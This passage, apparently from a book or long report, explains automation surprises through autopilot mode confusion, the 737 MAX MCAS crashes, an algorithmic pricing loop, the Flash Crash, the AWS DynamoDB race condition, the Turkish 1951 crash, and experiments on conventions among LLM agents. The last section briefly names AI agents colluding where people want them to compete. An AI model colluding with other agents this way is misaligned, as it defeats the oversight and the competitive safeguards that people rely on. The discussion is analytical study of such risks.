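The last two settings are both below the aircraft, yet they have opposite effects. The autopilot compares the new setting with the altitude at which capture began, here 25,000 feet, and removes the limit if the setting is lower. No cockpit display shows that altitude. Rushby tested two mental models against these rules. A pilot who believes the aircraft always goes to the newly dialled altitude will be surprised by an endless climb. A pilot who follows the training manual expects an endless climb whenever the aircraft has already passed the new altitude, and will be surprised when it descends and levels off. Rushby concluded that no model based on the displayed information could track the autopilot, and he called the design unacceptable.

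Degani and Heymann make the same point about training. Pilots who were taught the hidden rule would know that the starting altitude matters but not what it was. A pilot could in principle find it by watching for the mode change and reading the altimeter at that moment, but pilots don't fly that way. Only a better display or a different rule would remove the surprise.

The weakest part of the method is the pilot's model, which the analyst has to guess from training material or common sense. Rushby defended this by saying that he was looking for error-prone designs, not for the thoughts of a particular pilot. The search will still miss surprises that depend on an unusual misunderstanding. He also acknowledged that the method doesn't account for pilots who have trouble recalling the right mental model or have too much to attend to. In one version he added a pilot who sometimes misremembered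 whether the limit was armed, and found that a light showing whether it was armed prevented every surprise that followed from the pilot's own actions. But this simulated pilot reads the light and acts in a single step, while the real captain acted a tenth of a second after the display changed, far too soon to have read it.

A clean result is also only as reliable as the model of the machine. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, note that such proofs apply to "an appropriately scaled model" of a system. Rushby's models had between 7 and 14 states, and he did not know whether they matched the real DC-9 or MD-88 autopilots. This kind of search can also show that a surprise is possible, but not how often it will happen. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*,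 later combined the exhaustive search with simulation.

### What pilots know and what they report

Two studies of working pilots fill part of the gap. The questionnaire by Mauro and colleagues, the source of the runway-change case, went to 202 airline pilots and covered five scenarios. All the pilots received the take-off scenario, and half received each of the other four. An answer counted as acceptable if it gave an accurate cause, even without explaining how that cause produced the behaviour. The table covers the usable questionnaires.

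| What the aircraft does | Pilots | All their explanations acceptable | None acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overshoots a radio beam after a sharp turn | 89 | 83% | 9% |
| Keeps climbing after the pilot dials in a lower altitude during capture | 89 | 49% | 42% |
| Does not turn just after take-off | 178 | 48% | 32% |
| Misses the approach after a runway change | 89 | 29% | 58% |
| Misses altitude restrictions on a programmed descent | 89 | 21% | 61% |

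The abstract by Mauro and colleagues gives the range of complete and correct answers as 19% to 86%. These appear to be counts of pilots rather than percentages, since 19 of 89 pilots explained the programmed descent and 86 of 178 explained the take-off. The correct range is 21% to 83%.

Scores fell as the automation became more complicated. Most pilots could work out the overshoot from what they knew of manual flying. The take-off and capture scenarios have no equivalent in manual flying, and pilots had to remember a rule. Pilots could explain the last two scenarios only if they knew how the flight computer stores and uses a flight plan, which they cannot see from the cockpit.

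Flying experience did not predict the scores, even though captains averaged 10,854 flight hours and first officers 2,418. Neither did hours in automated aircraft or the source of a pilot's automation training. Fewer than one in twenty pilots said they knew only a little about automation. Perhaps flying teaches pilots little about these rules because the aircraft seldom shows them why it behaved unexpectedly. Mauro and colleagues blamed training that teaches procedures without the reasons behind them. They recommended teaching, for each mode, what it controls, where its data come from, what its target is, and what happens when it reaches the target or fails to.

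Pilots who thought the flight computer was more predictable gave better explanations. This fits the idea that predictability depends on what the observer knows, but a questionnaire cannot show whether the pilots' knowledge or their view of the computer as predictable came first.

The capture scenario closely resembles the incident that Degani and Heymann studied. They had called the hidden rule practically unknown among pilots, yet about half of the pilots in Mauro and colleagues' study gave acceptable explanations. The findings are compatible if a pilot could get credit for saying that the autopilot was already in capture mode, without knowing about the hidden altitude. Mauro and colleagues' own explanation, that an autopilot in capture mode does not respond to further inputs, is incomplete because an autopilot that merely ignored the new setting would have levelled off at the old one.

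Trippe and Mauro found 234 surprises in American crews' incident reports. In 73% of them, the aircraft did something unexpected, such as leaving its course. Another 15% were changes in the automation itself, such as an autopilot disconnecting, and 12% involved displays or vanished flight-plan data. Trippe and Mauro classified only ten cases as unexpected mode changes. Mode confusion could still be common, because they sorted the reports by the event that surprised the crew. For example, they would have counted the captain's climb through 5,000 feet as an altitude deviation.

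In 64% of all cases, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially without the crew noticing. Air traffic controllers noticed before the pilots in 24% of the altitude deviations and 63% of the course deviations. Pilots' actions triggered 84% of the altitude surprises whose source Trippe and Mauro could identify. This fits the capture case, in which a seemingly harmless adjustment had an effect that showed up only later.

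More than half of the surprises occurred during arrival and approach, and only 13% in cruise, which usually takes up much more of a flight. Controllers issue more instructions during an approach, and pilots reprogram the automation to comply, which gives pilots more chances to make an error and to discover an earlier one. Pilots took manual control in 45% of the 200 cases in which Trippe and Mauro could compare the level of automation before and after the surprise, and recovered with some form of automation in the rest.

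### Correct actions on false information

The autopilots in the capture cases had accurate information about the aircraft's altitude. A model checker of Rushby's kind gives the machine and the pilot's model the same events, so an aircraft that its rules treat as near 5,000 feet is always near 5,000 feet. A real machine relies on its sensors, and if one is wrong, the machine can do something dangerous while following a sensible rule.

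Discussions of this problem usually start with a warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950, he wrote that any decision-making machine that could not learn would be "completely literal-minded", and that people should not let it decide their conduct unless they had first examined the rules by which it acted. He considered a machine that could learn no safer, because it would not necessarily make decisions that people would accept.

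In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener argued that machines that learn can also be literal-minded. He used W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes on a magic paw for £200 and receives it as a payment from his son's employer after the son dies in a factory accident. Magic, Wiener wrote, grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". A machine set to win a war game would likewise pursue victory even if that destroyed its own side, unless the definition of victory included survival. He thought the danger was greatest when nobody could inspect the process until it had finished. He added that he would not want to ride in the first trial of a self-steering car without a handle for taking over.

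*Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, 2024) traces its argument to Wiener's 1950 warning but uses "literal-minded" in a different sense, to describe a system that cannot tell whether its model of the world matches the world it is in. In Jacobs's story, the wish goes wrong because the father left something out of it, and a more accurate picture of the factory would not have helped him. In the cases that concern Dekker and Woods, the designers may have chosen a good goal, but the system pursues it with a false picture of its situation. Neither kind of machine can check whether the result makes sense to the people it affects, but the remedies differ because a better sensor does not fix a badly stated goal.

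Dekker and Woods think a mismatch becomes dangerous when the automation is also "strong, silent, and difficult to direct". Strong automation has the authority to act on its own, sometimes against the pilot. It is silent if people cannot easily see what it is doing or will do next, and difficult to direct if they cannot easily make it do something else. A weak system with false information is a nuisance. If a strong system clearly shows what it is doing, the crew has a chance to step in. They took the 737 MAX as their main example because it combined all of these weaknesses.

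### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both accidents involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software Boeing had added so that the new model would handle like the previous one. If the nose pitched up too far, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose back down.

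MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A false high reading was enough to make MCAS push down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally. Pilots could have managed one push, but MCAS could stop after ten seconds and start again five seconds later, repeating this for as long as the reading stayed high.

The Lion Air pilots did not know that MCAS existed, because neither the manuals nor their training had mentioned it by name. Boeing had also delivered 80% of the worldwide fleet without a working alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors. According to Dekker and Woods, the company knew about the fault before the first accident, but the US regulator learned of it only afterwards.

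Barshi, Degani and colleagues reconstruct the Lion Air flight from the pilots' side in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*. The confusion began before MCAS activated. As the aircraft lifted off, the captain's control column started to shake, and it kept shaking for the rest of the flight. The shaking warns of a stall, a loss of lift that can make an aircraft fall. Within seconds, further alerts indicated that the left and right instruments disagreed about altitude and airspeed. On a 737 the two sides have separate computers and displays, and the crew have to work out which side is right. The captain called for the checklist for unreliable airspeed, but the first officer had trouble finding it.

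The pilots then retracted the flaps, the panels that give a wing extra lift at low speed. This is normal after take-off, but it armed MCAS, which works only with the flaps up. When the nose went down, the captain ordered the flaps out again, which stopped MCAS from acting, and corrected the stabiliser. Barshi and colleagues think the flight could have landed safely if the flaps had stayed out. Somebody retracted them again, and the published transcript contains no discussion of it.

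From then on the captain countered each push with a thumb switch that moves the stabiliser electrically. Dekker and Woods stress that MCAS moved the stabiliser faster than this switch could, yet the captain rebalanced the aircraft every time. He never mentioned what he was doing, and Barshi and colleagues suggest that he may not have been fully aware of it. After 21 activations he asked the first officer to take the controls. The aircraft was flying steadily, so the first officer had little reason to suspect how much work it took to keep it steady. The first officer did not use the switch enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

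A detail of the controls made the behaviour even harder to understand. The autopilot can also drive the stabiliser too far, and on earlier 737s as on the MAX, a pilot can stop this by pulling the column the other way, which operates a switch under the cockpit floor. Boeing disabled the switch whenever MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to work while the pilot was pulling back. Pulling on the column could therefore stop the movement or have no effect, depending on which system was responsible, and the pilots could not tell which it was. When false information activated MCAS, a standard response failed because of a mode hidden from the crew. Barshi and colleagues drew this part of the system as a formal model, which showed the conflict plainly. The aircraft's behaviour looked random to the crew, although the engineers could predict it exactly.

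The Ethiopian crash is the better test of whether knowing about MCAS was enough, because the pilots had supposedly learned about it and the procedure for disabling it. Under that procedure, introduced after the first accident, pilots cut electric power to the stabiliser and turned it by hand with a wheel in the cockpit. But the aircraft had gained so much speed in the dive that the pilots couldn't turn the wheel against the force of the air on the tail. They could only restore the electric power, which also restored MCAS. Because the sensor reading was still false, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

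### Ordinary errors and ordinary fixes

Many engineers would object that none of this calls for a general theory of machines that follow instructions literally. Boeing made identifiable mistakes with well-known remedies. It could have used both sensors and shut MCAS off when they disagreed, allowed only one activation, and described the system in the manual. Some defenders of the design go further and say that the automation never failed, because the software met its specification and only a sensor was faulty. Others note that the crews could have stopped MCAS by leaving the flaps extended or cutting the electric power sooner.

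Dekker and Woods accept that standard methods could have dealt with the sensor, but they object to treating only the software as "the automation". The aircraft's behaviour depended equally on the sensor, the alerts and the crew's means of intervening, and an analysis that leaves these out will overestimate how reliable the whole system is. Analysts found a way for the crews to recover, but they had time and information that the crews lacked. Dekker and Woods also argue that the pattern recurs, in infusion pumps that deliver the wrong dose and in the runaway trading software that caused huge losses at Knight Capital, with each industry repairing its own case and treating the next one as new.

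Wiener had raised a related doubt about fail-safe devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly. He considered them legitimate against a danger that people understand but of very little value against one they have not recognised. That argument does not fit the 737 MAX well, because the danger was known. In 2015 a Boeing employee asked whether a single faulty sensor could make MCAS act wrongly, and the company's test pilots dismissed the concern. Boeing did not apply the usual protection, which was not required because the company had classified MCAS as not critical to safety.

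The objectors are probably right on the narrow question, since comparing the two sensors would very likely have prevented both crashes. It would also have given the machine a crude test of whether its information was correct, although two sensors frozen in the same position would give the same false reading. Dekker and Woods make a stronger case when they ask why known protections go unused than when they call the risk inescapable. Their evidence that it is inescapable is a set of serious accidents, which cannot show how often powerful automation acts on false information without doing harm. They also say that the costs of better design do not outweigh the risks, but they cite the largest losses and do not compare costs across ordinary projects.

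Their practical proposal does not depend on the broader claim. They want designers to treat misbehaviour by powerful, silent automation as a main failure to plan for, whatever its cause. An engineer would then have assumed that MCAS was pushing the nose down when it should not, and asked what the pilots could see and do about it. To answer that, someone would have had to find out whether a pilot could turn the trim wheel by hand in a fast dive.

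## How automated systems surprise people by acting on each other

The 737 MAX pilots faced a powerful system acting on one false reading. Automated systems also act on each other's outputs, and the result can surprise people even when every program has accurate data and follows a sensible rule. The risk grows with coupling, the degree to which a change in one system quickly and directly changes another. Coupling is central to the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents".

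Four mechanisms produce many of these surprises. In a feedback loop, a system's output returns to it as input through another system. In a race, the result depends on which of two programs acts first. Systems that look separate may depend on the same component without anyone realising. And one system may mask another's failure by compensating for it until it no longer can.

### Two pricing programs and a book about flies

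In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) describes a feedback loop that his biology laboratory came across. A researcher there wanted to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook from 1992. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper of which cost $1,730,045.91.

Eisen watched the prices of the two new copies and found a pattern, which Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon* (2011) quotes. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. According to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, Eisen thought profnath wanted to be the cheapest seller by a small margin. He guessed that bordeebook did not own a copy and charged more because it would have to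 buy one elsewhere to fill an order.

Each rule is harmless against a rival whose price stays still. A program that undercuts a fixed price of $100 will move to $99.83 and stop there, and a program that adds 27% will move to about $127 and stop. When the two programs follow each other, one full round multiplies profnath's price by both numbers:

0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684

After n rounds, the price is therefore:

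P(n) = P(0) × 1.2684ⁿ

Prices grow without limit when the product of the two multipliers is greater than 1, stay level when it equals 1, and shrink when it is less than 1. Since profnath undercut by so little, any markup by bordeebook above 0.17% would have started the climb. Bordeebook's markup was 27%, so the price doubled about every three days.

The recorded prices confirm both multipliers. Ten rounds raise profnath's price from $1,730,045.91 to about $18.65 million, a factor of about 10.8, and bordeebook's response is then within $100 of the highest recorded price, $23,698,655.93. Nobody recorded the starting price. If it was $106.23, the price to which profnath later returned, the book would have cost $1,145 after 10 rounds, about $12,300 after 20 and about $133,000 after 30, and would have passed $1 million on the 39th, in less than six weeks at one round a day.

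The price peaked on April 18, 2011, according to Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million*. Somebody at profnath then spotted the problem and cut the price to $106.23, and bordeebook's price automatically followed to $134.97, 1.27059 times as much. Bordeebook's rule was evidently still running, so the climb would have started again unless profnath also changed its program.

Anyone who knew both rules could have forecast these prices weeks ahead, but each seller knew only one, and neither rule alone suggested a price in the millions. The runaway price is a simple case of emergent behaviour. It did little harm because the loop ran once a day and no buyer was likely to pay.

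### The Flash Crash

Trading programs respond to each other in fractions of a second, so a feedback loop among them can do damage before anyone understands what is happening. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the main US share indexes were already more than 4% below the previous day's close when they fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints these figures from the summary of the official report, which the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published that September.

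The regulators traced the plunge to an order to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. A large investor wanted to protect its shares against a falling market and used a program to sell the contracts. As WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains, the program sent orders to the market at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how fast the contracts sold. It sold all the contracts within 20 minutes.

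Tying sales to volume is cautious when heavy trading means that there are plenty of buyers, as it usually does. On May 6, much of the volume instead came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell at very high speed, passing the same contracts back and forth. The report called this a "hot potato" effect. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 p.m. these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. Total volume in those seconds must have been about 55,000 contracts. Under the 9% rule, that volume would justify selling nearly 5,000 more, even though the busiest buyers in the market had kept almost none of what they bought.

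A threshold like the one for the booksellers applies here. Suppose every contract the program sold led to k trades within the next minute, counting resales. The program would then sell 0.09 × k further contracts for each one it had just sold. If k were above about 11, the program's own sales alone would make it sell faster and faster. This is a simplification, because most trading that day had other causes, and nobody can observe how many trades a particular sale set off.

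The fall spread from futures to shares through other traders, who buy futures and sell shares when futures become cheaper than the shares they represent. This normally keeps prices consistent. Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. the futures fell by about 3%, and this trading brought SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, down by 3% as well. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange halted trading for five seconds, and prices then began to recover.

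CME, the company that runs the exchange, disputed the emphasis on one seller. Misunderstood Finance (2010) quotes its response that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume of 5.7 million, and less than 9% of the volume during the sale. CME added that the market's mood was evident well before the order, and that the investor's orders were legitimate and consistent with normal practice. The 9% figure is weak evidence, because a program set to sell 9% of the volume will account for about 9% of it however much its sales inflate the total. The argument about mood is better, since the market was already falling before the plunge, according to the official summary.

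Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that others in the industry also doubted the findings, and its headline suggested that the hot potato "may be a red herring". In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year. His orders may have helped push prices down, but they do not rule out a loop. The volume rule and the rapid resales show how a loop could have worked. It is uncertain how much of the fall a loop caused, because the market was already falling and several groups were selling at once.

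### A race between two copies of one program

Feedback loops amplify a change over many rounds, whereas a race can cause a failure in a single step. A race may go unnoticed for years because the steps almost always happen in a safe order. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a race that disabled a large part of the internet on October 20, 2025. AWS (Amazon Web Services) rents computing power and storage to other organisations, and DynamoDB is one of its databases. The failure began in northern Virginia at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19.

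To reach DynamoDB, a program looks up DynamoDB's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book, and receives the numerical address of a machine that can handle the request. AWS has so many machines that it automates the upkeep of these addresses. A program called the DNS Planner regularly writes a new plan listing the machines to use and each one's share of traffic. Another program, the DNS Enactor, copies the plan into DNS. AWS runs three independent copies of the Enactor in separate locations, so that if one stops, the others can carry on.

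Before an Enactor applies a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then works through a list of addresses, and if another Enactor is updating the same address, it waits and tries again. After finishing, it deletes plans that are many generations old. These rules are reasonable and normally work because an Enactor finishes quickly. That night one Enactor was unusually slow, for reasons AWS does not explain.

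| Step | Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | DynamoDB's address record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that its plan is newer than the last one, and it is | | Earlier plan |
| 2 | Keeps retrying while the Planner writes many newer plans | Applies one of the newest plans to every address | New plan |
| 3 | | Starts deleting very old plans | New plan |
| 4 | Writes its own plan, by now very old, over the new one | Is still deleting | Old plan |
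| 5 | | Deletes the old plan | Empty |

The check in the first step was correct at the time but out of date by the fourth, and no rule required the Enactor to check again. The fast Enactor's clean-up then removed a plan that was old enough to delete but had just come back into use. This emptied the record, so no program could find DynamoDB through its main address in the region. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that stopped every Enactor from applying another plan, so the spare copies could not repair the damage and engineers had to do it by hand.

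If the slow Enactor had finished slightly earlier, the fast one would have overwritten the old plan with the new one, but if it had finished slightly later, the old plan might already have been gone. A search like Rushby's is better suited than test runs to finding such an order of events, provided the model lets one program be arbitrarily slow.

### How the failure spread

Engineers identified the cause within 50 minutes, and customers could reach DynamoDB again by 2:40 a.m. The wider disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m., because many other AWS services depended on DynamoDB and did not simply resume when it came back.

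The longest delays involved EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. A program that manages EC2's physical machines holds a "lease" on each one and uses DynamoDB to check every few minutes that the lease is still valid. While DynamoDB was out of reach, leases gradually expired. Virtual servers that were already running kept running, but a machine without a lease could not take new ones. When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to renew leases across the whole fleet. There were so many that renewals timed out before they finished, and every timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse". The feedback loop began only after the original fault was gone. Engineers had no established procedure for it and tried several remedies before they limited incoming work and restarted some of the computers that run the program. They had all the leases back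 by 5:28 a.m.

New servers could now start, but the program that sends them their network settings had a large backlog, so many started without a working connection. This disrupted another service, AWS's load balancers, which spread requests over many servers. As a safeguard, a health checker removes any server that appears broken. It tested new servers before their network settings had arrived, recorded failures, and took healthy equipment out of use, then put it back when the next test succeeded. The constant switching overloaded the health checker, and the resulting delays triggered an automatic response that withdrew still more working capacity. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned this response off, and the healthy equipment came back into service.

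Some services far from Virginia depended on systems there. For about an hour and a half, customers of Redshift, a data-analysis service, could not run queries with one common type of login in any AWS region, because Redshift looked up their user groups through a system in northern Virginia. AWS describes this dependency as a defect. Customers who had kept their data in Europe to avoid trouble in America had no obvious way to know that the dependency existed.

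The customer support site failed in a subtler way. It switched to another region, as its designers intended. They had also designed it to bypass a program that supplies account details if that program gave no usable response. But the program returned invalid information, which the site accepted, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, calls the outage a "benchmark failure" for modern layered systems, in which a single breakdown in one organisation takes away critical services from many others that seem unrelated to it. AWS's account supports this for the company's own services, listing each dependency. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. Its other repairs aim to slow the spread of future failures. They include a cap on how much capacity a load balancer can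 remove and a limit on new work when queues grow long.

### When one system hides another's failure

The first failure in the AWS outage was obvious at once, so airliners offer clearer examples of failures that stay hidden because another system makes up for them. Rayo and colleagues (2025) re-analysed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents to learn how automation had helped or hindered crews when something went wrong. They used a form of process tracing, which reconstructs an event step by step, and centred it on the automated systems rather than on the pilots' decisions, which traditional accident analysis often follows. They traced how mismatches between the people, the machines and the actual situation arose and ended.

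Woods summarises the results as six findings. The first is that automated systems can interfere with the crew and with each other. One system can hide the misbehaviour of another, or compensate for it until the aircraft reaches an unusual state that is harder to recover from. The second is that automatic protections against failure can themselves fail. They may miss a dangerous situation, or raise a false alert that leads pilots to do the wrong thing.

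The third finding is that dependencies between systems can carry an isolated fault from one to the next. In a complex aircraft, such a link can mean that two devices meant to back each other up offer no more protection than one. Rayo and colleagues' fourth finding is that misbehaviour gets harder to diagnose as automation grows more complex, and the fifth is that crews struggle to keep track of which system controls what. The sixth is that time limits what crews can do, since misbehaviour can speed events up and may come at a busy stage of the flight.

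The study examined eighteen events that had already gone wrong, so it cannot show how common these problems are. It set out to examine help as well as hindrance, but all six findings describe difficulties. Under a separate theme, Woods's summary describes the crew as central to resolving them, by changing which automated systems are in control.

The crash of Turkish Airlines flight 1951, which the Dutch Safety Board investigated, illustrates most of the findings. On February 25, 2009, a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul was approaching Amsterdam with 135 people on board. It had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. The right one worked, but the left one read −8 feet, and the aircraft's systems treated this as valid. The crew were using the right autopilot, which took its height readings from the right altimeter. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, used the left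 altimeter even when the right autopilot was flying, and the pilots had no information about this link.

The aircraft joined the descent path late and from above, so it had to lose both height and speed. At about 2,000 feet, the autothrottle switched to the mode it normally uses just before touchdown and reduced the engines to idle. The cockpit display showed the mode's name, RETARD. But the pilots wanted low power at that moment, so the aircraft seemed to be behaving normally.

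Once the aircraft reached the correct path, the engines should have sped up to hold its speed, but they stayed at idle. The autopilot had accurate height information and kept the aircraft on the path by raising the nose further and further, which slowed the aircraft. This removed the clearest sign that the autothrottle was not working properly, because the pilots would probably have looked for a reason if the aircraft had sunk below the path. The falling airspeed was on their displays, but the captain, the first officer and a third pilot aboard as an extra observer all missed it while the crew completed the landing checklist.

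At 460 feet the control column began to shake, warning of a stall. The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward. The captain then took over, and when the first officer let go, the autothrottle pulled the levers back to idle. The captain disconnected it, but the levers did not go fully forward until nine seconds after the warning had started. By then the aircraft had stalled, with only about 350 feet left to recover. It hit a field short of the runway, and nine people died, including all three pilots.

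The aircraft had two altimeters and two autopilots, but this redundancy gave no protection because the autothrottle depended on one altimeter. The crash was still avoidable. The same fault had occurred twice in the aircraft's previous eight landings, and both times the crew disconnected the autothrottle and added power themselves. The Dutch Safety Board also concluded that the crew of flight 1951 should have abandoned the approach, as the rules required, because the aircraft was not yet stable at 1,000 feet. Doing so would have saved them even if they did not understand the altimeter fault. But the three trained pilots had to catch the problem from one falling number, which supports another theme in Woods's summary: "People monitoring automation that is monitoring automation creates new observability demands." Observability is how easily people can see what a machine is doing and what it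 will do next.

### The outages of November 2026

Once people know that failures can spread through hidden links, they may start to see links everywhere. In November 2026, seven large organisations had technical trouble within a week. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports the cause that each one gave.

| Date | Organisation | What happened | Reported cause |
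|---|---|---|---|
| November 11 | Microsoft | Email and other workplace tools failed worldwide | A hidden defect in a network fix |
| November 13 | Federal Aviation Administration | Flights stopped nationwide for over four hours | A malfunction in its network |
| November 16 | United Airlines | Departures were late | A system outage |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Payments were late | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
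| November 17 | Apple | The App Store and other services failed | An internal update |
| November 17 | Marriott | Customers had trouble signing in | A technical issue |
| November 17 | National Security Agency | A classified network went offline | Scheduled maintenance |

Conspiracy theories filled social media. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the disruptions were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft said its outage was not caused by AI or AI agents. Someone did break into an unclassified CIA system, but that was a separate event.

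Failures can also coincide because organisations respond to the same news, even if their systems aren't connected. In October, AI helped to find serious security flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations hurried to install patches. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that after this patching some systems did "not come back up" as expected, and that this was what had happened at the National Security Agency. His explanation doesn't easily fit the other failures on the list. Microsoft, for instance, began installing its faulty fix in the summer, months before the PHP warning.

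Whether seven outages in seven days is too many for chance depends on how many occur in an ordinary week, and few people count them until a big one makes the news. After Microsoft's failure and the grounding of flights, a sign-in problem at a hotel chain became a national story. The official statements do not prove that the outages were independent, because the companies released few details and hidden dependencies are hard to find. But in the AWS case, engineers could identify the empty address record, the expired leases and the order in which each service failed, and no one has produced a comparable chain of failures for November 2026.

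## Unexpected behaviour in groups of AI agents

AWS's engineers could reconstruct their outage step by step because every program in it followed written rules. Someone investigating a group of AI agents has no such rules to work from. Most agents run on large language models (LLMs), which learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. Each agent's output becomes another's input, as with the two booksellers' pricing programs, but that input can be a request, an argument, a false report or new instructions rather than just a number to multiply.

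*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) warned that developers were testing AI systems in isolation even though the systems would soon interact. It distinguishes three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market. Some unintended behaviour in experiments with groups of agents is hard to classify this way because it was not clearly a failure.

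### Conventions that nobody chose

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) tested whether agents would settle on a shared convention without anyone proposing one. The study used the naming game, which researchers had earlier played with people. A program picks two agents at random from a group, usually of 24, and each chooses a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they do not. Each agent's prompt contains the rules and a record of its last five rounds. It does not mention a wider group, so the agents have a reason to match their current partner but no reason to seek agreement across the group.

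The researchers ran the game with Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 from Meta and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. Matches were rare at first, then one letter spread until every agent in the group used it. Llama 2, the oldest model, was the slowest to reach agreement. Groups of 200 agents also agreed on a letter, at about the same speed, and so did groups that chose among all 26 letters.

The agreement itself is not very surprising, since the points reward matching and a simple mathematical model of the game predicts it. It was odd, however, that some letters won far more often than others, because all ten were equally good and each should have won about equally often. The favourites also differed from one AI model to another.

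Some of this came from the preferences of individual agents. When the list included the letter A, agents overwhelmingly chose it from the start, and the group settled on it. But another version of the experiment used only two letters, Q and M. None of the four models showed a statistically significant preference when each was tested thousands of times with an empty memory, yet their groups still favoured one letter.

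The responses of Llama 3.1 show how this can happen. With an empty memory, an agent chose M 50.8% of the time. The average over the possible memories was 48.7% after one round and 56.3% after two. The largest imbalance appeared in agents whose first two rounds had both ended without a match. Those that had tried M and then Q went back to M in 85% of cases, while those that had tried Q and then M went back to Q in only 45%. The two figures would be equal if the model treated the letters alike. The small advantage for M then grew, because agents met M more often in successful rounds and kept using it.

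Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that a group can be biased even if its members are not, but the members are unbiased only when their memory is empty. The gap between 85% and 45% is a property of each individual agent, and a tester could find it by giving a single agent the right memories. This is difficult in practice because there can be so many memories to try. An agent has 1,024 possible records of five rounds when the game uses two letters, and ten billion when it uses ten, even though every message is a single letter. Agents that exchange whole sentences have far more possible histories than anyone could test.

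The researchers also tried to overturn conventions by starting groups in full agreement and adding committed agents, which always used the other letter. In a comparable experiment with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough to change the convention. Among the AI agents, the share needed ranged from 2% with Llama 3, which is one agent in a group of 48, to 67% with Llama 2. Llama 3.1 groups that started on their weaker letter abandoned it without any committed agents. The comparison between models is rough, because the Llama 3 groups were larger and had shorter memories. Still, two groups in full agreement can look the same but need very different shares of committed agents to change their convention.

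### Agreement among a thousand agents

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) did not even award points. Half the agents start with one meaningless option, such as "k", and half with another, such as "z". A program then picks one agent at random, shows it a list of its "friends" with the option each supports, and asks which option it wants to support. The agents have no memory, and the prompt does not ask them to agree. The researchers tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. The final version of the study appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026.

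In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Llama 3 70B moved towards full agreement but did not reach it in the time allowed, an average of ten choices per agent.

To explain these differences, the researchers measured how strongly the majority attracts an agent. Let m be the share of the group that supports the first option minus the share that supports the second. The probability that an agent chooses the first option is then approximately:

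P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β is what De Marzo et al. call the majority force. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random. Suppose 60% of the group supports the first option, so m is 0.2. With β at 0.5, an agent chooses that option 55% of the time, which is less than its current share, so the majority shrinks. With β at 2, the agent chooses it 69% of the time, and the majority grows. The threshold is β = 1, and it works like the one in the booksellers' price loop.

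A growing majority does not guarantee full agreement, because agents occasionally choose the minority option even when nearly everyone else has agreed. For large β, the chance that an agent does this is about e^(−2β). In a group of N agents, the expected number choosing the minority option falls below one when β exceeds about ½ ln N, which is 2 for a group of 50 and 3.5 for a group of 1,000. At β = 2, a group of 1,000 would have about 18 such agents at any time and would almost never agree completely.

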